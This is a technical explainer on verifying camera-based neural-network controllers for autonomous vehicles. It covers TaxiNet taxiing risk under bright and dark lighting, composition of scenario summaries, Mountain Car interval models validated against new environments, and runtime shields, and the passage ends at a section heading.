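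The study assumes that its images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter. Pasareanu's slides on this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the result as an "average-case" analysis if they are not, and add that the system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, but an average over day and night may not describe any actual taxi run.

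### Separate tables for bright and dark images

Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and built an abstraction from each. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The pooled accuracy was 69.99%, which implies that about 43% of the images were bright.

They also counted position and heading together, as pairs, which drops the assumption that the two kinds of error are independent. One misreading accounts for much of the difference between the lighting conditions. In the dark, the network often reports that the aircraft is centred and pointing left when it is actually pointing straight ahead:

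| True state | Lighting | Images read correctly | Images read as centred, pointing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 |
| Centred, straight | Dark | 499 | 621 |
| Left of the line, straight | Bright | 475 | 39 |
| Left of the line, straight | Dark | 125 | 765 |

When the aircraft is centred in the dark, the network gives this wrong answer more often than the correct one. The controller then turns right, which takes the aircraft off the line. The same wrong answer does no harm when the aircraft is left of the line, because it needs to turn right anyway. So in the last row, the network is wrong about most of the images, but the controller usually gives the correct command.

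### Scenarios and their summaries

A scenario (e, H) means that environment condition e holds for H steps. Watson and colleagues use 20 steps for TaxiNet, so their two scenarios are (bright, 20) and (dark, 20). If P_e is the table of one-step probabilities under condition e, the table for the whole scenario is the matrix power P_e^H.

The error state has no exits, so we separate it from the others. The *summary* of a scenario is a pair (A, b). The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s finishes the scenario in state s′ without an error, and b(s) is the probability that it reaches the error state during the scenario. For TaxiNet, A is a 15-by-15 table and b is a list of 15 numbers, whatever the length of the scenario or the size of the network.

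If the starting state has probabilities x = (x₁, …, x₁₅), the risk of an error during the scenario is the weighted average x·b. The product xA gives the probabilities of the finishing states. These add up to less than 1 because some runs have ended in error, so dividing them by 1 − x·b gives the distribution among the runs without an error.

Two scenarios with summaries (A₁, b₁) and (A₂, b₂), one after the other, have the summary

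(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The first part is the probability of surviving both scenarios and finishing in each state. The second part is the probability of failing in the first scenario plus the probability of surviving it and then failing in the second. An engineer can therefore compute one summary for each condition and multiply the summaries for any sequence of bright and dark conditions.

Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario that has only two ordinary states:

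| | to s₁ | to s₂ | to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| from s₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| from s₂ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first two columns are A and the last is b. Running the scenario twice gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 from s₁, and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 from s₂.

The example also shows how to reason about a whole set of starting distributions. Suppose it is known only that neither state has a probability above 0.7. This is a *precondition*, and since x₁ + x₂ = 1 it means that x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The risk in one run of the scenario is

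0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0.1 + 0.1x₁,

which is at most 0.17, when x₁ = 0.7. Among the surviving runs, the probability of finishing in s₁ is

x₁′ = (0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1x₁) = (0.2 + 0.4x₁) / (0.9 − 0.1x₁).

This rises steadily from 0.37 at x₁ = 0.3 to 0.58 at x₁ = 0.7. Both values are between 0.3 and 0.7, so the survivors satisfy the precondition again, and the limit of 0.17 also applies to the next run of the scenario.

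The paper mistakenly gives the bound in this example as 0.15. It should be 0.17, because a start of (0.7, 0.3) has a risk of 0.17. The precondition x₁ ≤ 0.5 would make 0.15 correct. Survivors would then have x₁′ of at most 0.4/0.85 = 0.47, so this stricter precondition is preserved too. The mistake doesn't affect the method or the TaxiNet results.

### Risk when the light changes

For TaxiNet, the nominal start requires the aircraft to be centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. The rest of the probability may fall on any of the other states. A looser start requires only that the aircraft be within 4.8 metres of the line with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever its heading. The table gives the greatest risk of an error over two 20-step blocks:

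| Lighting in the two blocks | Nominal start | Looser start |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled, then pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

These are exact maxima within the model, because the risk x·b is linear in x and the worst permitted start can be found with a linear program. The first result can be checked by hand. Over two bright blocks, the risk is 0.009 from a centred, straight start and 0.221 from the most dangerous of the 15 states. The worst nominal start puts probability 0.9 on the centred, straight state and 0.1 on the most dangerous one, which gives 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030.

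From the nominal start, darkness in either block multiplies the risk by at least 10, and from the looser start by at least 3.7. The order of the blocks also matters, because an aircraft with a bad start can use a bright block to get back to the line before the dark one begins. If the dark block comes first, an aircraft in the most dangerous state reaches the error state in that block with probability 0.829. The order changes the risk by less than 0.05 from the nominal start, but from the looser start the risk is 0.371 with the bright block first and 0.570 with the dark block first.

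The risks from individual starting states also reflect the misreading described above. In a single dark block, the most dangerous start is in the outer band on the right. The safest is in the outer band on the left, where an aircraft that keeps turning right unnecessarily has the most room. The risk from there is 0.265, compared with about 0.3 from the centre.

An engineer can also set an acceptable risk and find the starting states that meet it. With a limit of 0.05, seven of the 15 states qualify for two bright blocks, but none qualifies for even a single dark block. Positioning the aircraft better beforehand therefore could not reduce the risk in the dark block to 0.05, which would require a better network, a different controller or more light.

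### What pooling hides

The pooled rows of the table come from a model that uses one abstraction for all the images, as the 2023 study did. From the nominal start, it gives a risk of 0.307, which is ten times the risk on a taxiway that stays bright and little more than half the risk on one that stays dark. An airline that taxied only by day might therefore reject a system that works fairly well for it, while one that taxied only at night would underestimate its risk by almost half.

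Pooling also changes how often errors occur in a row. The pooled model in effect redraws the lighting at every step, although real darkness persists across steps. In the model, a dark image is therefore often followed by a bright one, and the controller can recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misreads 10% of bright images and 50% of dark ones, that half of all runs are dark, and that three misreadings in a row cause an accident. For any three steps, the pooled model gives an accident probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. The true average is (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.063, more than twice as high.

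For TaxiNet this second effect seems to be small. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and 57% dark throughout, the same split as in the images, the average of the two worst-case risks would be about 0.33, close to 0.307. The main drawback of using a single number is that it doesn't show that the risks in bright and dark conditions are very different.

The same objection applies to the bright and dark sets. "Dark" may cover both dusk and a moonless night, and 0.551 would then be an average over them, just as 0.307 is an average over day and night. Splitting the set again would help if there were enough images, but there would still be lighting levels between any two that an engineer chose.

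### Computing time

To build a summary, Watson and colleagues run PRISM from each of the 15 states to compute the probability of finishing in every other state and of reaching the error state, which takes about 240 queries per scenario. Building all the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Computing every worst-case risk for both their case studies then took less than 0.2 seconds.

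Preparing the summaries takes 80 seconds, after which they can be used for any sequence of bright and dark blocks. This saves time when sequences are long or numerous, since a direct analysis of 64 bright blocks took 482 seconds. For one short sequence, direct analysis is faster, and PRISM analysed two bright blocks this way in 7 seconds. The network's size barely affects these times, because the network runs only once on each image, before the analysis begins.

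### A bound for any order of conditions

A designer often can't say in advance how many dark stretches will occur or when. Watson and colleagues handle this with a rule that extends the precondition check from the two-state example.

Suppose there is a precondition φ and a number ε such that, for every scenario on the list and every starting distribution that satisfies φ,

- the risk of an error during the scenario is at most ε, and
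- the distribution among the surviving runs satisfies φ again.

Whichever scenario comes first, the aircraft survives it with probability at least 1 − ε. The survivors satisfy φ, so they too have a chance of at least 1 − ε of surviving whichever scenario comes next. After k scenarios the probability of survival is at least (1 − ε)^k, and the risk is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This argument does not depend on the order. In the two-state example, ε is 0.17 and the bound for two runs is 1 − 0.83² = 0.311. The exact worst case is 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.301, so the rule overestimates it by only about 0.01.

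Finding a suitable φ is the hard part. Watson and colleagues choose ε and let φ contain every starting distribution whose risk is at most ε in each scenario. The first requirement then holds automatically, and a program called Z3 checks the second. If the check fails, they try a larger ε.

For the dark scenario alone, the check was run for every ε from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and it failed only from 0.27 to 0.30. However, it succeeds trivially for ε up to 0.26, because the safest start in the dark has a risk of 0.265 and so no starts are permitted. Between 0.27 and 0.30 a few starts are permitted, but the runs that survive may finish in positions from which the next dark block is riskier than ε.

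For bright and dark together, the search succeeds at ε = 0.306. The bound grows quickly:

| Number of blocks, k | Steps | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.97 |

After five blocks, we can conclude little more from this than that the aircraft may survive. The 0.52 for two blocks is consistent with the 0.551 for two dark blocks in the earlier table because the starts differ. The nominal start allows a probability of 0.1 on the most dangerous state, so its risk in one dark block is about 0.35. That is above 0.306, so this start does not satisfy φ.

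Watson and colleagues plot the bound beside the true worst case, which they find by trying every order of the blocks and every permitted start. Their tabulated results show how close the two are at k = 2. The worst state has a tenth of the probability and contributes between 0.083 and 0.1 of the 0.551. The other nine tenths must then have a risk of between 0.50 and 0.52, which is the risk over two dark blocks for an aircraft that starts exactly centred and straight. That start satisfies φ, so the bound of 0.52 is almost exact.

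The large numbers therefore come from the aircraft's error rate in the dark, not from the rule. In this model, the aircraft has about a 30% chance of an error in each dark block, so a bound that covers five dark blocks in a row has to be high.

The bound is much looser for sequences that are mostly bright, because the rule uses the same ε for every block. The bound for four bright blocks and one dark one is also 0.84, although the actual risk from a centred start is probably about a third. If a designer knows a run has only five blocks, it makes more sense to multiply out the summaries for all 32 possible orders. The rule is more useful when the number of blocks is large or unknown and ε is very small. For bright blocks alone, the search succeeds at ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten blocks to 9.6%.

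### A race car on an unknown track

The second case study is a simulation inspired by F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous race cars. A small neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 distances measured by a laser scanner. The conditions are types of track (left turn, right turn and straight). Watson and colleagues took this idea from *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, by Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues. Each scenario lasts 30 steps. Hitting a wall or failing to reach the end of the segment in time counts as an error.

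From a nominal start, the worst-case risk is 0.069 over four right turns, 0.338 over four left turns, and zero, to the precision of the results, over four straights. A designer might therefore allow the car on clockwise loops but not anticlockwise ones.

A right turn, two straights and a left turn have a risk of 0.514, which is higher than the 0.338 for four left turns. Adding up a typical risk for each segment would never give this result. The first three segments probably leave the car in a bad position for the left turn, since starting on the right side of the track raises the risk over four left turns to 0.804. The matrix A carries information about the car's position from one segment to the next, so a list of error rates by condition cannot replace the summaries.

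The any-order rule gives mixed results. For straights alone, Z3 confirms a precondition with ε = 0, so the model car never crashes, however many straights it meets. For right turns and straights, the smallest successful ε is 0.13, and the bound for five segments is 0.50. Adding left turns raises ε to 0.74 and the bound for just two segments to 0.93. The last two results cover every track that could be built from the listed segments, including untested ones, but the numbers are too high to justify letting the car drive.

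### How far the assumptions hold

Watson and colleagues advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. In the TaxiNet model, for example, the aircraft can move a whole band sideways in one step. The comparison between lighting conditions is more reliable than any single figure, but it also depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the state and the lighting condition fix the probabilities of the network's outputs, although the real error rate may vary within a band. The model also draws each output independently of the previous one. Pasareanu's slides list skid marks among the things that vary from image to image, and a skid mark that causes a misreading at one step is likely to be in view at the next. If a misreading has probability 0.3, three in a row have a probability of 0.027 when they are independent, but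 nearly 0.3 when one mark causes all three. In the second case the model would understate the risk, for the same reason that pooling can.

Joining scenarios similarly requires the state at the end of one scenario to contain everything that affects the next. This is automatic in Watson and colleagues' models, where all scenarios have the same finite list of states. It is harder in a driving simulator, where speed and heading can take any value. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, simulated straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts separately and estimated what would happen on routes made from them. They gave more weight to runs that began in states where the previous segment tends to end.

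In 27 of their 28 tests, the estimate was within about 0.08 of the result from simulating the whole route. In the other test, the estimate was 0.426 and the simulation result was 0.310, which Pomalapally and colleagues attribute to a poor match between the states where one segment ended and those where the next began. The method lets engineers reuse the same runs for many routes. In 15 minutes it produced 14.6 times as many runs as simulating whole routes. Its estimates then differed by 0.029 on average from its estimates with 1,000 runs per type of segment, while the whole-route estimates differed by 0.039 from those with 1,000 runs per route. But the method gives only statistical estimates for particular routes, and no bound for every possible order.

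The TaxiNet analysis also allows the light to change only at the end of a 20-step block, so the bound of 0.52 for 40 steps doesn't cover a shadow that falls at step 7 and lifts at step 12. The composition formula works for blocks of any length, and one-step blocks would allow a change at any step. But to get the same bound, the risk in each step would have to be at most 1.8%, since 1 − 0.306 is about 0.982^20, and the precondition would have to hold after every step in either light. Exact results for 40 one-step blocks would require checking about a trillion possible sequences of bright and dark, too many to try one by one.

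The counts are a further source of error, because Watson and colleagues use the measured frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, with no confidence intervals. The 2023 study calculated intervals for the final risk, but only for runs of up to four steps, because longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. It also left out transitions that had never occurred in the data. Peper and colleagues put intervals around the probabilities in the abstraction itself.

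Splitting the images by lighting makes this problem worse. Boeing's collection has only 398 images from the outer band on the left. Divided among three headings and two lighting conditions, they average 66 per row of the tables. If a mistake never occurs in 66 images, its true probability could still be as high as 4.4%, at 95% confidence. This band is also closest to the edge, where one wrong command can end the run. Using more lighting levels would make each condition more uniform but leave fewer images for each.

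The race car analysis also assumes a perfect detector of the current condition. The car's controller uses different steering rules for left turns, right turns and straights, and the model always gives it the correct segment type. A real car would have to recognise the segment from its sensors. If it mistook a left turn for a straight, it would apply the wrong rules, and none of the three summaries describes that case. A designer could add a scenario for each of the nine combinations of actual and detected segment, along with the probability of each confusion. The TaxiNet controller does not have this problem because it uses the same steering rules in bright and dark conditions.

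More images, shorter blocks and extra scenarios could relax several of these assumptions without changing the method. Handling a continuous change in lighting would require changing it, because each summary covers a single condition and the any-order rule covers only the summaries on the list. Watson and colleagues leave continuous shifts to future work, along with abstractions for vehicles whose state is continuous.

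## Mountain Car: checking a verified model against a new environment

The taxiing analysis covers only the lighting conditions it lists, and it treats measured error frequencies as exact. Peper and colleagues relax both assumptions. They put a range around each measured probability, prove a property of the resulting model, and then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely the model is to fit there.

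The camera example is Mountain Car, a standard test problem for learned controllers. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) supplies the neural network that estimates the car's position from an image of the whole scene. A second network receives this estimate and the exact velocity, and decides whether to push left, push right or coast. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, and the car succeeds if it reaches 0.45 within 200 steps.

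### From images to a worst-case probability

Peper and colleagues first divide the car's positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles. They collect 100 images with the car in each tile, run the network on them, and sort its position errors into 11 bands. The number of errors in each band gives a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of probabilities reasonably consistent with that count. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the probability at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the probability at which the same is true of a count this high or higher.

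As a simpler example, suppose a robot must read two signs correctly to finish a run, and its network reads all 20 test images correctly. If the true error rate were p, the chance of reading all 20 correctly would be (1 − p)^20, which equals 0.025 at p = 0.1684. The interval for the error rate is therefore 0 to 0.1684.

The second step is to run a model checker, which finds the worst result the intervals allow. The robot does worst when its error rate is 0.1684 at both signs. It then finishes with probability 0.8316² ≈ 0.69, so the worst-case failure probability β is 0.31.

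In Mountain Car, two cars that start in the same tile may move to different tiles, so Peper and colleagues also calculate where the corners of each tile lead and have the model checker use the worst of the possible next tiles. The result is an interval Markov decision process, which is an interval Markov model with some choices that have no assigned probabilities. Checking the corners doesn't prove that the model covers every case, since a neural controller could output a different action in the middle of a tile. In their tests, though, the model contained all the real behaviour, and about four-fifths of its transitions had no real counterpart.

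### Testing the model in a new environment

Suppose the robot now moves to a dim warehouse, where engineers test its network on ten images with known signs. The third step uses these images to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rate in the warehouse still lies inside the old interval. It begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what is believed before seeing the data. Peper and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every possible set of output probabilities as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. If the network misreads one of the ten images, then

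1 − γ = 1 − 0.8316^11 − 11 × 0.1684 × 0.8316^10 ≈ 0.58.

With more than two outputs, the same update gives a Dirichlet distribution, and a computer estimates 1 − γ by drawing random samples from it and counting how many fall inside all the intervals. For the robot, the result depends on the number of mistakes as follows:

| Mistakes in ten new images | 1 − γ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
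| 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.005 |

Combining this with the model checker's result gives a nested guarantee:

Pr_belief [ Pr_run (the run succeeds in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

After one mistake, we can say with 58% probability that the robot will finish at least 69% of its runs in the warehouse. After two mistakes, the probability that this bound holds drops to 28%. The guarantee weakens gradually as evidence of a shift grows, whereas a conventional statistical test would either reject the old model or not.

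A low 1 − γ means that the old proof may not apply, so the remaining 42% in the first case is not the probability that the robot is unsafe. If the error rate were 18%, just outside the interval, the robot would still finish 67% of its runs. A new environment can even fall outside the intervals because it is easier than the old one, if the original network made enough mistakes to put the lower end of an interval above zero. Engineers therefore need other evidence to decide whether the vehicle is safe.

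The outer probability also depends on the prior, especially when there are few images. In one example, Peper and colleagues have 28 readings from a single tile, all in four of the 11 error bands. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary reading to every band, so the seven empty bands receive 7/39, or 18%, of the expected probability. This is one reason 1 − γ can be well below 1 even if the environment hasn't changed.

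Each tile has its own value of 1 − γ, and Peper and colleagues summarise these values by their median. They avoid the minimum because a single tile with little data could pull it close to zero. But the nested guarantee requires the new environment to fit in all the tiles a run can reach. If it had an independent 99% chance of fitting in each of 576 tiles, it would have only a 0.3% chance of fitting in all of them. The median is therefore useful for comparing environments, but it can't replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

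### What the experiments tested

In the first experiment, a simulated agent without a camera moves across a 12-by-12 square towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It can estimate the waypoint's position only with random error. It succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates from each, the model checker PRISM proved a success probability of at least 0.69 from the corner (0, 0) and at least 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

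To create shifted environments, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the agent's estimates. They ran 1,000 trials in each of four unshifted and ten shifted environments:

| Environment | Success rate | Median 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (four tests) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shift of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| Shift of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| Shift of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

The other seven shifted environments also scored zero, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly. But the test was easy, because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the model's lower bound of 0.58. They left out the smaller shifts, which they couldn't label conclusively, and the smallest shift in the table is larger than the 2-unit radius of the target. These results show that the method detects severe shifts, but not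 how 1 − γ behaves under moderate ones, where the gradual weakening would be most useful.

The 1,000 trials also measure the success rate directly. With no failures in 1,000 unshifted runs, the true success rate is at least 99.5% at 99% confidence, a much stronger result than the model's 58%. Validation is more useful when engineers can photograph a new taxiway from known positions but can't yet let the aircraft steer itself on it. They could also use the same photographs to check several controllers.

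For Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images. In one example, this raised the error in the estimated position from 0.01 to 0.25, a large error on a track 1.8 units long. They report a proven success probability of 0.9991 from two starting points, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 (the car's maximum) and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06.

Both starting points are easy, because the car is already moving fast up the right-hand slope. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives equations for a version of the problem with a slightly stronger engine:

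position′ = position + velocity
velocity′ = velocity + 0.0015 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

By these equations, a car at the first starting point reaches the goal in four steps even if it pushes the wrong way every time, so the result shows little about perception. Peper and colleagues report no bound for the usual start, at rest at the bottom of the valley, where the controller depends on the camera for many steps. They acknowledge that systems like this are hard to verify because the model easily becomes either too conservative or too large.

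The Mountain Car model was validated only on 50 new runs with the same noise level as before, so neither experiment tested whether the method can recognise a shift in camera images.

### Wider intervals prove less

Engineers can make the old model fit more environments by widening its intervals. If the robot's interval had 99% confidence instead of 95%, its upper end would rise from 0.168 to 0.233. After one mistake in ten images, 1 − γ would increase from 0.58 to 0.76, but the proven chance of finishing a run would fall from 0.69 to 0.59. An interval from 0 to 1 would fit every possible environment, but engineers couldn't prove anything useful with it. Peper and colleagues found the same trade-off in both experiments when they varied the confidence level.

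Tile size can have an even larger effect. In the waypoint experiment, reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the proven success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998, while 1 − γ fell from 0.46 to 0.41. The 0.9998 is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 to 0.84 in the main results, which use the same tile width and confidence level. Peper and colleagues don't give the starting point for the tile-size test, so a different start may explain some of the gap.

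The confidence level also applies to only one tile at a time. In Mountain Car, the method splits a 5% allowance for error among the 11 bands in each tile but not among the 1,008 tiles. On average, up to about 50 tiles could therefore have at least one interval that misses the true probability, but the proof requires every interval to be correct.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the allowance by the number of bins, which widens the intervals. If the network gives the same output for all 100 images in a Mountain Car tile, the lower end of the interval is 94% by the first method, and would be 88% if the allowance were also divided among the tiles.

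They also allow for changes within a bin. Their example is a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle ahead. In their synthetic version, the probability of detection falls smoothly from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. An interval for the average over this bin may exclude the probabilities at the bin's ends. They therefore fit a smooth logistic regression curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across each bin, and extend that bin's interval by that amount in both directions.

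Suppose there are ten images for each metre near 35 metres, and the network detects the obstacle in half of them. Using ordinary 95% intervals to keep the example simple, the result depends on the width of the bin:

| Bin width | Images | Interval from the count | Added at each end | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.24 | 0.15–0.85 |
| 5 m | 50 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.12 | 0.23–0.77 |
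| 1 m | 10 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.02 | 0.16–0.84 |

The 5-metre bin gives the narrowest final interval. A wide bin needs a large extension, and a narrow one contains too few images.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method with an object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They built the model from 181,000 images taken while approaching a parked car at a steady 6 metres per second. In 500 separate braking trials from 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70. The model's range of safety probabilities agreed with this result for every bin width they tried. Without the extension, it agreed only for small bins, and a model built from plain frequencies did not agree for any bin width.

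The guarantee assumes that the true detection probability varies within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. A detector that fails at one particular distance, perhaps because of a reflection, could violate this assumption while changing the curve very little. The extension also covers only changes in the vehicle's distance from the obstacle. Thickening fog could change the detection probability at every distance, and the method does not bound that change.

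### Blocking unsafe actions while the vehicle runs

Intervals can also help select a vehicle's actions while it is moving. A shield is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks those that are too risky. Scarbro and Mangal start with a shield for a vehicle whose state is always known, which lists the permitted actions for each state. A real vehicle's readings are imperfect, so their program uses the readings and actions so far to calculate a range of possible probabilities for each state. It allows an action only if, even in the worst case, the probability that the action is permitted in the vehicle's actual state reaches a set threshold.

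In their worked example, the vehicle is in state 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. It then receives a reading that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

The highest probability is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate a probability of 0.73 and allow the action.

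Scarbro and Mangal tested this in simulation on the TaxiNet taxiing model, with each shield set to minimise failures. With the interval shield, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck because the shield allowed no action. With a shield that used single estimates, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck. At a threshold of 0.95, the formal guarantee is only a 0.95^20 = 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, but 66% of the simulated runs at that threshold avoided failure. The interval shield takes 83 milliseconds per decision on this 16-state model and was impractical on a model with 82 states.

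*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, conformal prediction, which makes the network return a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers use calibration data to choose how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a given probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set contains both "left of the line" and "right of the line", for example, there may be no action that is safe in both, and the vehicle gets stuck.

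Scarbro and Mangal compared the two methods on simulated taxiing images:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single estimates | 47% | 15% | 38% |

None of them works well enough for a real aircraft. A shield can stop a controller from acting on a doubtful reading, but it can't supply information that the camera didn't capture.

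The two methods also cover different shifts. The conformal guarantee requires the vehicle's observations to follow the same distribution as the calibration data, and the shield itself can break this condition by changing where the vehicle goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee. This control-based shift does not affect the interval shield, which has separate probabilities for each state.

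The interval shield also covers changes in the environment, even from one step to the next, as long as every probability stays inside its interval. It does not protect against larger changes, such as TaxiNet's loss of accuracy in the dark. The simulations do not test this, because even their adversarial versions use error rates from inside the intervals. After nightfall, the shield would keep approving actions based on the daytime intervals, with no warning that they no longer applied.

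### One environment at a time

The kind of validation Peper and colleagues propose could reveal this mismatch, but only if engineers first collect images in the dark and record the vehicle's true position for each. They can do this before opening a service at a new airport, but collecting such data is much harder for a kind of fog the vehicle has never operated in.

The result also holds only for the environment that supplied the data. A good fit at visibilities of 100 and 200 metres does not prove a good fit at 150 metres. Pooling images from many fog densities could hide the risk in the thickest fog, as pooling hid the risk in darkness in the taxiing model.

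To cover a range of conditions, engineers could widen the intervals to allow for every value of θ, or bound the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. For Mountain Car, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* instead models how noise alters the images. Using this noise model, the paper divides the ranges of noise levels and starting positions into small intervals and verifies that the car climbs the hill for each. The proof covers noise levels between the sampled ones, provided that the noise model is accurate there.

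## From two lighting levels to a continuous range: a worked extension of the taxiing example

Watson and colleagues analysed TaxiNet in two conditions, bright and dark. We can extend their example by letting a number θ describe the light, from 0 for their dark images to 1 for their bright ones, and asking what a proof for every θ in between would require. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result, although its main bound has published proofs.

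### Safe at both ends, unsafe in between

The cheapest method would be to test the two ends and assume that no level between them is worse. Glare shows why this can fail. Suppose that a low sun shines into the camera only at middling light levels, and that the probability of failure during a run is

0.01 + 1.2θ(1 − θ).

The risk is 1% at both ends of the range and 31% at θ = 0.5. An engineer who accepts a risk of up to 5% would approve the aircraft after testing only the two ends.

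In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane at different times of day. Under a clear sky, it did very well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, when the runway was still brightly lit. The aircraft's own shadow had moved into the camera's view, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. Dark stratus cloud made performance much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm.

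After Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on images from a wide range of conditions, it performed consistently all day. The afternoon dip therefore came from what the first network had learned, and a different network could dip at other times. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes another camera-guided taxiing system, in which the aircraft did better at 9 pm than in the morning from some starting positions because darkness hid a runway marking that confused the network. It did worse at night from other positions.

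The closed loop can also make the probability of failure peak between the two lighting levels, even when the network's outputs have no such peak. Suppose an aircraft approaches a fork where both branches are safe, and takes two readings on the way. It follows one of the branches if the readings agree and ends up on the grass if they disagree. In the dark the network always outputs "left", in bright light it always outputs "right", and in between it outputs "right" with probability θ. The output distribution at each level is an exact blend of the distributions at the two ends. The probability of failure is 2θ(1 − θ), which is 0 at both ends and 0.5 when θ = 0.5. The fork is invented, but the formula comes from a small Markov chain in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* by Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019).

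A real network's outputs need not blend in this way either. If we pick a dark image half the time and a bright one the other half, the output distribution is the average of the distributions for the two images. But in an image taken at dusk, every pixel has an intermediate value. Suppose a network outputs "centred" when the brightness of some patch is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and "left" otherwise. A dark image with a patch brightness of 0.2 and a bright one with 0.8 both give "centred", but averaging their pixels gives a patch brightness of 0.5, so the network outputs "left".

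### How fast the risk can change

To prove anything about untested levels, we need to assume a limit on how quickly the network's behaviour changes with lighting. Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the output distributions at θ and θ′ is at most δ = L·|θ − θ′|, for some constant L.

Now imagine two aircraft that start in the same state and run for H steps, one at light level θ and the other at θ′. Their output distributions have at least 1 − δ of their probability in common. We can therefore draw the two outputs together so that each has the right distribution and they are equal with probability at least 1 − δ. Equal outputs lead to equal steering commands, and so to the same next state. The two aircraft then stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. If they never separate, either both fail or neither does, so their failure probabilities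 differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^H ≤ H·δ = H·L·|θ − θ′|.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound on the left for Markov chains, including those with continuous states, and show that it is tight, so improving it requires knowing more about the chain. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument for reinforcement learning. Their ε is twice the total variation distance, so δ corresponds to ε/2.

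The number of steps has to be finite. An aircraft with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step is certain to fail eventually, while one with no chance of failing never does. Over 40 steps, their failure probabilities differ by only about 0.4 percentage points. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) makes the general point that nearly identical models can differ greatly when there is no time limit.

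### The size of the grid

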